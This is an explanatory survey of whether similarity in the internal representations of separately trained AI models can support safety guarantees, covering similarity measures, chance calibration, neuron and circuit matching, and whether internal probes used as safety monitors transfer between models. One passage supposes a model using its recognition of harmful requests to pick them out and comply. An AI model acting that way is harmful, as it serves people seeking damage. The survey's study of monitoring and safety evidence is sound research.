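# Representational convergence across AI models as a basis for safety guarantees

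## How could similarity between models say anything about safety?

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to develop similar internal patterns of activity for the same inputs. Researchers have reported it among image classifiers, among language models, and even between image models and text models. Convergence could be useful for AI safety because, if all well-trained models shared a feature that affected safety, an engineer could expect to find it in a new well-trained model without first working out how that model operates.

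Working out how a model operates is slow. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied an image classifier called InceptionV1 neuron by neuron, and after thousands of hours they judged that they understood only a small part of it. Nobody has a full account of how a frontier model (one of the most capable systems of its day) works, and researchers would have to start again with each new release because its weights are new. *Zoom In* noted that if every network had its own unique set of parts, researchers would have to pick a few important models to study and "hope they stop changing every year", but models have kept changing since then.

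### What a network carries inside it

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron produces a number called its activation. A layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector that is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Formally, a representation is a function f: X → ℝⁿ that assigns n numbers to every input in some domain X.

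A feature is a direction in this space that responds to one recognisable property of the input, such as a curve in an image or the mention of a weapon in a prompt. Features sometimes correspond to single neurons, but often they don't. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They explain this by superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over many neurons and so can represent more features than it has neurons.

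Researchers commonly look for features with linear probes or sparse autoencoders. A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a property from the activations. The researcher collects activations for inputs with known labels, fits a vector of weights w, and treats the property as present whenever the score w·f(x) passes a threshold. This works only for properties that the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that approximates each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many dictionary entries at once. The researcher then inspects which inputs activate each entry and tries to name the feature it represents.

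A small invented example shows why comparing two networks takes some care. Suppose that each has a layer of two neurons, and that three prompts produce these activations:

| Prompt | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Passage from a war novel | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Chemistry homework question | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) |
| Instructions for a bomb | (5, 5) | (−1, 7) |

In network A, the first neuron responds to weapons and the second to chemistry. In network B, neither neuron has a clear meaning. Yet B's vectors are A's vectors rotated by about 53 degrees, so the distances between prompts are the same in both networks. The bomb instructions, for example, are 5 units from each of the other prompts. A weapons probe for A is w = (1, 0) with a threshold of 2.5. Rotating the probe by the same angle gives (0.6, 0.8), which returns 5, 0 and 5 on B, the same scores as the original probe on A. If the probe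 is copied to B without being rotated, it returns 3, −4 and −1, so it flags the novel but not the bomb instructions.

Real networks come close to this. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) reports on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, trained from scratch several times on pictures of handwritten digits. The coordinates differed between runs, but the distances between images stayed roughly the same. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), joining the compressing half of one trained autoencoder to the rebuilding half of another produced wrong images. Representing each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs instead reduced the joined models' error by a factor of 5 to 35.

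Joining networks in this way is also a test of similarity, called model stitching. The researcher takes the first layers of network B and the last layers of network A, freezes both, and trains one simple layer between them. In the example above, the stitching layer would learn to undo the rotation. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define a stitching penalty:

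min over s of L(A₍>ℓ₎ ∘ s ∘ r) − L(A)

Here r is the representation taken from B, s the stitching layer, A₍>ℓ₎ the part of A after layer ℓ, and L the error on the task. The penalty was at most about 3% in error for image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and at most about 5% when one network was trained on labelled images and the other on unlabelled ones. The stitching layer has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. To check that theirs had not done so, Bansal and colleagues stitched in an untrained network and got a high penalty.

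Even so, a low penalty can mislead. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that in small networks they could feed a late layer of one into a much earlier layer of another and still reach high accuracy. They suspect that the stitching layer finds a representation that differs from the one the receiving network normally uses but happens to give similar results. A successful stitch is therefore good evidence that one network can use another's information, but it leaves open whether the two hold that information in the same form.

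### Three claims of convergence

Universality, the oldest claim considered here, is about the components of networks. Olah and colleagues propose that different networks learn analogous features and circuits, where a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. If the strongest form of the claim holds, they imagine that researchers could compile a periodic table of visual features once and consult it for every model. They found curve detectors in four families of image classifier, but they call their evidence anecdotal. Correlation between two neurons does not establish that they are the same feature, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would be active on many of the same pictures.

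*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as models improve, their whole representations approach one shared statistical model of reality. It compares networks by the inner products ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩ between their representations of pairs of inputs, which stay the same if a representation is rotated. The paper treats a photograph and its caption as two projections of the same underlying event, so a network trained on either kind of data learns the statistics of those events. It argues that models should converge because few representations can serve many tasks, larger networks are more likely to reach the best one, and training favours simple solutions. Its mathematical argument holds strictly only if each kind of observation preserves all the information in the event, which captions do not. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*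 (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the representations converge to.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which comes from alignment research, starts from the structure of the world instead of the network. In a box of gas, collisions soon scramble the position of every molecule, and only a few quantities, such as the total energy, the volume and the number of molecules, remain useful for predicting anything elsewhere. According to the hypothesis, in most physical systems a short summary likewise carries nearly everything that matters at a distance, and many different learners, including humans, will arrive at about the same summaries. The theory of natural latents tries to make this idea precise. If the hypothesis is right, a model's internal concept of a tree would be close to a person's, and perhaps its concept of harm would be too. This is easier to believe for trees,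 since the human concept of harm may owe a good deal to human history and social instinct.

Today's models might also resemble one another simply because they learn from much the same human-made text and photographs by similar methods. Similarity of this kind could still be enough for safety purposes, provided that the next model learns from similar data in a similar way.

### From a shared representation to a safe model

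None of these hypotheses is about safety as such. To get from any of them to a conclusion about a particular new model takes three premises, in which X is some fact about representations and S is some safety property:

1. Sharing: the well-trained models of a certain class all have X.
2. Fixing: any model that has X also has S.
3. Membership: the new model belongs to that class.

It follows that the new model has S. The argument is valid, but there is considerable doubt about its premises.

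A claim that models share X needs an exact statement of X and a measure that stays at zero when two networks have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Fabian Gröger, Maria Brbić and colleagues, reports that common measures fail this test. In EPFL's plain account of the work, *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Brbić asks why a measure should show any similarity between two random networks that have never been trained. After her group corrected for this, only local similarity remained. In the models' representations, cars lie near other cars and animals near other animals, but the larger geometry can differ from model to model.

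That finding is a problem for the fixing premise. If X were "the same geometry up to a rotation", the weapons probe could be transferred from network A to network B by applying the rotation. But if X is only "the same inputs are neighbours", a straight boundary separating the dangerous prompts from the rest in A may have no counterpart in B. Much of the difficulty of the approach is that a weaker X is easier to show in all models but implies less about any of them.

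Fixing has two further problems. One is determining what a representation represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a direction in the activations responds to both lies and fiction. It might represent lying, or it might represent lying-or-fiction, and measures based on covariance can't determine which. Two models could share this direction perfectly, and a lie detector built on it would mistake fiction for lies in both.

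The other problem is that what a model can represent doesn't determine its disposition, or what it tends to do. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, found that models with similar representations still diverged in their reasoning. The paper compares this to mammals, whose early visual systems all contain edge detectors but whose brain systems for planning and movement differ greatly between species. This matters for safety because a model that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones could use that ability either to refuse the harmful ones or to pick them out and comply.

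The argument must show that a model belongs to the class of well-trained models. This requires a definition of "well-trained" that someone can check before knowing whether the model is safe, or else the argument is circular. Huh and colleagues restrict their claim to systems optimised for many tasks. They allow that special-purpose systems may rely on shortcuts, and they say that robotics does not yet show the same convergence. A frontier release also differs from its predecessors on purpose. It may be larger or trained by a new method, and somebody has to argue that the difference does not matter for X.

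An auditor who measures X directly in the new model can rely less on sharing and membership. The argument then depends entirely on fixing, and convergence only makes it likely that the measurement will come out well. This role for convergence is smaller but probably easier to defend.

### How strong a guarantee, and of what

The word "guarantee" covers claims of very different strength. The four levels relevant here are a proof, a bound with a stated error, a statistical claim and a reasoned safety case. The first three are a simplified version of the kinds of guarantee that *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes among verification methods. The survey instead links safety cases, which it calls assurance cases, to testing, which does not provide provable guarantees.

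A proof shows that the property holds for every input in a stated set. If the property fails, the method produces a counterexample. But Huang and colleagues report that verifying even simple properties relating inputs to outputs can be NP-hard, so in practice the computation can become infeasible as networks get larger.

A bound with a stated error can also be proved, but it is a weaker claim. Suppose that, after the best rotation, the new model's vector for every input is within distance δ of the old model's. A probe's score can then change by at most ‖w‖δ, where ‖w‖ is the length of the probe's weight vector. In the example, ‖w‖ is 1 and every score is 2.5 away from the threshold, so no verdict changes if δ is below 2.5.

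The phrase "every input" is a problem because an auditor who has measured δ on a sample can make only a statistical claim, which holds with a stated confidence for inputs like those in the sample. If 300 randomly drawn prompts produce no failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such prompts is below about 1%. This bound doesn't cover prompts that an attacker selects. An auditor arguing from convergence also has to sample models, and there are far fewer models than prompts.

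A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It may combine theorems, test results and expert judgement. Huang and colleagues base their idea of certification on the car and aviation industries, where a manufacturer must satisfy an authority before deployment, and they treat testing as a way to support a safety case when proof is infeasible. Combining a proof with weaker evidence does not make the conclusion a proof. If a theorem proves the fixing premise but only a sample of models supports the sharing premise, the conclusion is statistical at best.

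How much similarity between models can show about safety depends on the safety property S. The property closest to the representation is that a monitor of the model's internals works. For example, a probe that flags bomb instructions in network A also flags them in network B. Convergence is most likely to help here, because the monitor reads the representations that the models are supposed to share. A working monitor shows an operator when to step in, but it does not make the model harmless.

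A model is behaviourally safe if it does not act harmfully in its stated use. This depends on the layers after the shared representation, which can turn the same vector into a refusal in one model and compliance in another, and on the tools and instructions the model receives in deployment. Similarity between models at a middle layer does not determine any of these factors.

Goals are even harder to infer from similarity between models. A goal here is an outcome that a model would work towards across many situations, including untested ones, so good conduct in every test is compatible with more than one goal. Finding the concept of a goal inside a model is not much evidence that the model has that goal. *Universality* (Yao and Feucht, 2024) summarises an argument by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas that language models represent the desires and intentions of the people whose text they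 predict, and adds that this is different from the model having such desires itself. Two models could share an accurate representation of greed even if only one of them, or neither, is greedy.

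## How much do representations converge once chance similarity is removed?

An engineer who wants to base a safety argument on convergence has to know what each similarity measure compares and what score two unrelated networks would get.

### Two measures of similarity

To compare two networks, a researcher runs the same n inputs through both and records one vector per input from a chosen layer of each.

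Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works on the inner products between these vectors. The researcher computes the inner product for every pair of inputs in the first network, which gives an n × n table K, and does the same in the second network to get a table L. Centring subtracts the averages from each table and leaves K̄ and L̄. The score is

CKA = Σ K̄ᵢⱼL̄ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K̄ᵢⱼ² · Σ L̄ᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. The score is 1 when the two tables match up to scale, and its minimum is 0. Networks A and B in the earlier weapons example, which differ only by a rotation, would score 1. Every pair of inputs counts towards the score, including pairs that have nothing to do with each other.

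Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses much less information. For each input i, the researcher lists the k inputs whose vectors lie closest to it in the first network, N_A(i), and the k closest in the second, N_B(i). The score is the average over all inputs of

|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

With k = 10, a score of 0.3 means that, on average, three of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. Distances are used only to determine which inputs are nearest neighbours. Moving all of one network's representations of animal pictures further from its representations of car pictures would change CKA but not the overlap.

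### The experiments behind the Platonic hypothesis

Huh and colleagues relied mainly on neighbour overlap. They compared 78 image models on 1,000 photographs of places, with k = 10, and sorted the models by how many of 19 image-classification tasks each could solve. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best model's performance. Models that solved many tasks had similar representations, while the representations of models that solved few varied much more.

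Their better-known experiment compared language models with image models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The image model received the picture, the language model received the caption, and the researchers checked whether the two models picked the same neighbours. They did this for every combination of layers and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image models, and the relationship was roughly linear. More detailed captions also raised the score. Yet the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest was noise or real disagreement.

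"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. It preferred comparing nearest neighbours because CKA also requires models to agree on how similar an orange is to Bill Gates, which may not matter. That choice is reasonable, but it means the paper's main evidence is about neighbours, while its hypothesis is about whole representations.

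### How much similarity comes from chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Brbić and colleagues) finds that a network's width d (the number of neurons in a layer) and its depth (the number of layers) both raise similarity scores without any real similarity.

Wider networks get higher CKA scores by chance. Suppose that, for each input, two networks each produce d random numbers, all independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The true covariance between any neuron in one network and any neuron in the other is zero, but the square of the covariance measured on n inputs averages 1/(n − 1). The numerator of CKA is proportional to the sum of these squares over all d² pairs of neurons, which averages d²/(n − 1). The denominator grows roughly in proportion to d when d is small compared with n, so two unrelated networks get a score of order d/n.

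Width doesn't affect the chance level of neighbour overlap. If the second network's k neighbours of an input were drawn at random from the other n − 1 inputs, each of the first network's k neighbours would be among them with probability k/(n − 1), so the expected fraction of shared neighbours is also k/(n − 1).

Depth matters because researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers. Two networks with L_A and L_B layers offer M = L_A × L_B pairs, and picking the highest score picks the luckiest one. Gröger and colleagues show that for unrelated networks the expected maximum is at most

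μ + Cσ√(log M)

where μ is the chance level for one pair, σ describes how widely the chance scores scatter and C is a constant. If both networks go from 2 layers to 128, M rises from 4 to 16,384 and the second term grows about 2.6-fold. This is an upper limit, and neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the number of separate chances. But the best-layer CKA between unrelated random data did rise with the number of layers in their simulations.

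For independent Gaussian vectors, the chance level of CKA is approximately d/(n + d), which is more accurate than d/n. With n = 1,024 inputs and d = 1,024 neurons, this gives 0.5, so a CKA of 0.5 would be no evidence of similarity. Lowering the chance level to 0.01 with the same number of neurons would take about 100,000 inputs. For neighbour overlap with k = 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098. The overlap of 0.16 in the Wikipedia experiment is about 16 times that, before any allowance for the choice of layers.

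### The permutation test

Real activations are not independent Gaussian numbers, so Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level from the networks' own vectors. In the Wikipedia experiment, this works as follows:

1. Compute the similarity score with each picture matched to its own caption.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that the pictures and captions no longer correspond, and compute the score again.
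3. Repeat the shuffle many times, for example 200.
4. Put the real score and the 200 shuffled ones in order, and take the 191st of the 201 as a threshold t. If the two networks are unrelated, the real score will exceed t at most 5% of the time.
5. Report the calibrated score max((s − t)/(1 − t), 0), where s is the real score.

A score at or below the threshold t becomes 0, and a perfect score stays 1. Suppose t is 0.50 for CKA and 0.01 for neighbour overlap. A raw CKA of 0.60 would fall to 0.20, while a raw overlap of 0.16 would fall only to 0.15.

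A researcher who reports the highest-scoring pair of layers has to apply the same selection to the shuffled scores. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the same reordering to every layer of the second network, recomputes the score for every pair of layers and keeps the maximum. Correcting each pair separately and then taking the maximum still inflates the result.

The 5% guarantee assumes that, if the networks are unrelated, every pairing of inputs is as likely as any other. A data set with clusters of related samples would violate this assumption, and the researcher would have to restrict the shuffling to preserve the clusters.

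The test removes chance similarity but may leave similarity that doesn't come from training. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that untrained language models scored higher on CKA than trained ones (0.864 versus 0.612). Two untrained networks of the same design may well give similar vectors to similar sentences. Shuffling destroys that match, so their unshuffled score could still exceed the threshold.

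### What is left after the correction

Gröger and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia experiment with 204 pairs of a language model and an image model, and tested how closely each similarity measure correlated with the language model's ability before and after calibration. Calibration reduced the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, another measure of overall geometry. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Calibrated CKA scores still correlated somewhat with ability, but they no longer rose systematically with model size. Comparisons of language models with video models showed the same contrast between measures, though neighbour overlap rose only for the larger video models.

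They also tested whether models agree on distances among nearby inputs, using a version of CKA that gives weight only to close pairs. After calibration, this measure showed no alignment. They conclude that models come to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* offers an explanation that treats a representation as a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the input, plus noise. An input's attributes are the same for every model, but how strongly a model weights each attribute, and which direction it assigns to it, depends on the model's design and training. A knife and a sword share many attributes, so they will be close together in any good model, but the exact distance depends on how strongly that model weights sharpness or age. The paper proves that if noise and interference between directions are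 small enough, the number of shared attributes nearly determines which inputs are neighbours.

### Is the agreement only local?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the calibration but objects to the word "local". Neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap covers only nearby inputs and records which ones are near, while CKA covers all inputs and compares numerical values. CKA's weak results could come from either difference.

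To find out which, You and colleagues used a measure that covers the whole set of inputs but ignores exact distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. To build the tree, one goes through the pairs of inputs from closest to furthest and links a pair only if no chain of links already joins them. The score is the fraction of links that two networks' trees share. On the same 204 pairs of models, every score was significantly above chance after calibration, and scores generally rose with the models' capacity.

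They then required the distances to agree as well. A link found in both networks counts in full only if its rescaled lengths D_A and D_B are equal, and otherwise its weight is

exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

where a smaller τ is stricter. They applied the same weights to shared neighbours. The table gives the weight of a link whose two lengths differ by 10%, followed by the average share of the original agreement that remained.

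| τ | Weight at a 10% difference | Neighbour overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some of this fall is automatic, as You and colleagues acknowledge, because τ = 0.01 requires lengths to match to within about 1%. Their stronger evidence is that the rise with model capacity also flattened as the requirement became stricter, both for nearby inputs and for the whole set. They conclude that the important difference is between relations and distances, not between local and global.

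The two papers therefore agree that distances converge much less than relations. They disagree about whether anything global converges, and the new evidence on this question is weaker than it looks. The spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of the tree's links join nearest neighbours. Two networks could share much of their trees through local agreement alone. Across the 204 pairs, tree overlap and neighbour overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968, so they may measure much the same thing. You and colleagues themselves say that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

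This dispute matters less for transferring a safety monitor than the result both sides agree on, because the error bound for the weapons probe depends on distances.

### How near is a neighbour?

An item's nearest neighbour depends on what else is in the data set. Among 1,024 assorted pictures, the nearest neighbour of a particular car may just be some other vehicle, because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that the overlap between an image model and a language model at k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. In the larger set, an image model may find cars in the same pose while a language model finds captions about the same make of car, so their neighbours differ even though both choices are sensible.

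When Koepke and colleagues scaled k with the data so that it always covered the nearest 1%, the agreement stayed stable. They infer that image and language models represent broad categories similarly but share little beyond that. On this reading, the "local" agreement that remained after calibration was already coarse, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1% of the set. They also found that overlap rises with language-model strength but levels off for recent models.

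These results are less damaging to a safety argument than they might seem. Agreement between models that work on the same kind of data persisted as the set grew, and an auditor would normally compare a language model with other language models. Most audits don't need the harder test of agreement between pictures and captions.

Some models do not converge even on the same kind of data. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action. They trained predictors of one design on top of seven different image encoders. The predictors with transformer encoders tended to become more similar to a chosen reference during training, but the similarity of the one with a ResNet, an older convolutional encoder, stayed near its low starting level. Li and colleagues attribute this to architecture.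 However, the ResNet version was also the worst planner in four of the five environments, so its weakness might explain the gap equally well. An auditor deciding which models count as "well-trained" would need to know which explanation is right.

### Agreement depends on the input

All the scores so far are averages over a set of inputs, and agreement varies between inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* shows this for single English words, using common words ordered by frequency and split into overlapping groups of 500. For each group, it measured the neighbour overlap between language models and text-embedding models, which turn text into vectors for tasks such as search. Overlap was highest for the most frequent words and fell roughly linearly with 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency. The error of a statistical estimate follows the same pattern, doubling when there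 are a quarter as many examples. The result held for words that every model reads as a single unit, and for nouns, verbs and adjectives separately. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in frontier models is unknown.

*Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* describes a way to find sentences and images on which models agree especially well or especially badly. Choosing high-agreement or low-agreement items predictably changed how well the models matched brain activity. Agreement also varies between dimensions of the same network. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* found that most dimensions of image networks are specific to one network and only a subset is widely shared.

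*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most informative test outside the training distribution. It compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, some of which read chemical formulas as text while others read the three-dimensional positions of atoms. On familiar kinds of material, the models that predicted energy well had similar representations, while the weaker models each had different ones. The researchers then tested models trained mostly on materials with molecules unlike anything in their training data. Nearly all of these models collapsed onto representations that carried little information about the molecules.

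Because of this collapse, the models agreed less about close neighbours on the unfamiliar molecules than on the familiar materials, but their global agreement was higher. Their overall geometry was more similar because they all failed to tell the molecules apart. An auditor who looked only at a global score would have concluded that the models agreed more on the unfamiliar molecules.

*Exploring the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Beyond In-Distribution Data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a less formal test on image classifiers. Different similarity measures still gave correlated results on ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen to lie outside the classifiers' training data, even though the classifiers labelled these images wrongly and with high confidence. The correlation broke down on randomly generated images. Correlation between measures is only indirect evidence that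 the models themselves agree, so the test adds little support, but its result is consistent with the idea that similarity can persist where models are wrong.

Average overlap is a poor basis for a safety guarantee because harm often comes from inputs that are rare in any ordinary sample. Suppose two language models have an average overlap of 0.60 on 1,000 prompts, 10 of which are dangerous. If the models lost all agreement on those 10, the average would fall to about 0.594, a change that could easily come from drawing a different 1,000 prompts. Attackers also have a reason to look for strange wording, where the results on rare words suggest agreement would be lowest.

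The obvious remedy is to measure agreement on dangerous prompts directly. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023), which compared models with people instead of with each other, suggests that similarity best predicts a model's other properties when researchers measure it on data like the data on which those properties matter. The auditor would still have to check that the models distinguish dangerous prompts from harmless ones that resemble them, because a shared collapse like the one in the chemistry models could otherwise look like agreement. The result would still cover only the kinds of attack the auditor had thought to include.

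## Do different models learn the same features and circuits?

Neighbour overlap and CKA compare whole layers, so a high score does not show whether two networks contain the same features or circuits. Some safety claims are about a specific feature or circuit. For example, suppose researchers trace a model's refusals to one circuit and show that rewording a harmful request does not bypass it. That result helps with a new model only if that model has the same circuit.

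### Matching image classifiers neuron by neuron

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers with the same architecture on the same photographs, changing only the random starting weights. All four reached about 58.7% accuracy. To test whether the networks had learned the same neurons, the researchers ran the validation images through two of them and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the same layer of the other.

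They then paired the neurons under two rules. One rule gave each neuron its most correlated counterpart, even if another neuron already had it, and the other rule allowed each counterpart only once. Many neurons got the same partner either way, and the best pairs responded to nearly identical image patches. But a growing share of neurons had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5, even under the looser rule:

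| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons without a match | 17% | 37% | 63% | 92% | 75% |

Two networks can hold the same information even when their individual neurons don't match. In the invented example of networks A and B, no neuron in B copies A's weapons neuron, but a weighted sum of B's two neurons reproduces it exactly. Li and colleagues looked for such combinations by predicting each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. On average, a reasonable prediction took 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In layers three to five, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. The researchers could not tell whether the networks had learned different things in those layers or the fitting had gone badly.

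They also sorted the neurons of both networks into clusters, so that a group of neurons in one network could match a group in the other. In one cluster, four neurons from the first network and three from the second all responded to green objects. One-to-one matching fails here because it leaves one of the four without a partner. The networks seem to share small groups of directions but represent them with different individual neurons.

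Five years later, Olah and colleagues made a bolder universality claim, which covered circuits as well as features. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), their evidence was that many image models have curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors (which respond where fine detail meets a smooth area) and build them with analogous circuits. These detectors sit in early layers, where Li and colleagues had also found the most matches. So their evidence, which they themselves called anecdotal, comes from the part of a network most favourable to their claim.

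### Small networks that researchers can take apart completely

Chughtai and colleagues ran a stricter test, using tasks simple enough that they could work out a network's whole algorithm. In each task, the network receives two elements a and b of a group and has to output their combination ab. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, such that every combination can be undone. For example, the 120 ways of reordering five objects form a group called S₅, since one reordering followed by another is again a reordering.

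Mathematicians can replace each element of a group with a matrix ρ(a), so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. They call this a representation, but "matrix encoding" avoids confusion with a network's activations. The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues describe has three steps:

1. Convert a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), and choose the c with the highest value.

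This works because the trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, and c = ab makes it so.

S₅ has six basic matrix encodings, apart from a trivial one, and a network can use several at once by adding their traces. Over 50 training runs that differed only in the random seed, the networks used different combinations of encodings. Most used two, typically a one-dimensional encoding that records only whether a reordering is even or odd and a four-dimensional one called the standard encoding. Some used more. Several encodings appeared only occasionally, and one never appeared. In the network the researchers studied most closely, deleting the standard encoding's product ρ(ab) raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which shows that the network depended on it.

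Chughtai and colleagues use these results to distinguish two kinds of universality. Strong universality means that all models trained in similar ways have the same features and circuits. Weak universality means that they draw on a common family of solutions, but which of these a particular model learns is somewhat arbitrary. The experiments, on seven groups and two architectures, support weak universality and count against strong universality.

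### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found differences between networks that seemed to go beyond the choice of encoding. Their networks learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. The experiments used 59 numbers instead of 12. Many of the networks placed each number a on a circle at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k. But two networks with the same circle could then process it differently.

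In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the two angles. Its score for a possible answer c is cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint between the two points. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoints for 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 10 + 6 all lie on the line through 2 o'clock and 8 o'clock, so that line stands for the answer 4. The score is

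|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which shrinks to zero when a and b are opposite each other. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre of the dial, although the sums are 8 and 10. The networks compensated for this by using several circles with different values of k. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% for three circles.

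Both kinds of network answered every question correctly, so an accuracy test could not have distinguished them. The algorithm a network learned depended on its design. The researchers varied the strength of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weights parts of its input, and found a sharp change from Pizza to Clock as attention grew stronger. In wider networks, this change occurred at a higher attention strength.

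Many networks used neither algorithm in its standard form. By a strict criterion, only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but Zhong and colleagues' percentages suggest that it is robust only within a certain range of designs and settings.

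### Is there one algorithm behind the variants?

Later work tried to defend universality by describing the networks more abstractly. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose that networks use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The exact method can't work on a dial of 59 numbers, because 59 is prime. In their proposed version, each neuron responds to a set of answers that lie near each other when you go round the dial in steps of a fixed size, and several such sets with different step sizes overlap on one answer.

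Each step size corresponds to a frequency, and the theory predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it has m frequencies chosen at random for a dial of n numbers, and its score for each answer is the sum of m cosine waves that all peak at the correct one. McCracken and colleagues prove that if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2q)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

then, with probability at least q, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than δm. For n = 59, q = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough. A dial a hundred times larger needs only nine. In the trained networks the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n, whether the design was one associated with Clocks, one associated with Pizzas or a simpler network without attention.

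On this account, the networks share a template, which McCracken and colleagues compare to a search procedure that two programmers implement with different data structures. The researchers don't know why adding a layer or a trainable embedding to a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding cuts the number of frequencies it uses from about n/2 to a handful.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm. They examined one trained network of each kind, both published by Zhong and colleagues. In each network, they grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and looked at the shape that the 59 × 59 possible inputs form in each group's activity. Both networks produced the same flat disc, with more than 99% of the variation in two dimensions. They conclude that the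 two designs are no longer a counterexample to universality.

The shared disc is good evidence about the first layer, but it doesn't by itself explain why the two networks' outputs differed. Zhong and colleagues had rated networks from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning that the correct answer's score depends less on the distance between a and b. Their Pizza example was rated 0.17 and their Clock example 0.85. Even on the newer account, a network that receives the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, is an exception, because it forms a torus (the surface of a doughnut) that takes up four dimensions.

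The group-operation result has also been challenged. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues (2024) analyzed networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions as Chughtai and colleagues had used, and found no matrix multiplication. They found circuits based on cosets, which are sets of equivalent elements, such as the numbers that leave the same remainder. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that coset-like circuits appear for every group, though their own experiments cover only modular addition. Two teams gave full accounts of the same kind of tiny network and disagreed about its algorithm, even though the first had checked its account by deleting components. An auditor who claims that two frontier models share an algorithm would run the same risk of error, with systems that are far harder to analyze.

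### How many neurons recur in language models?

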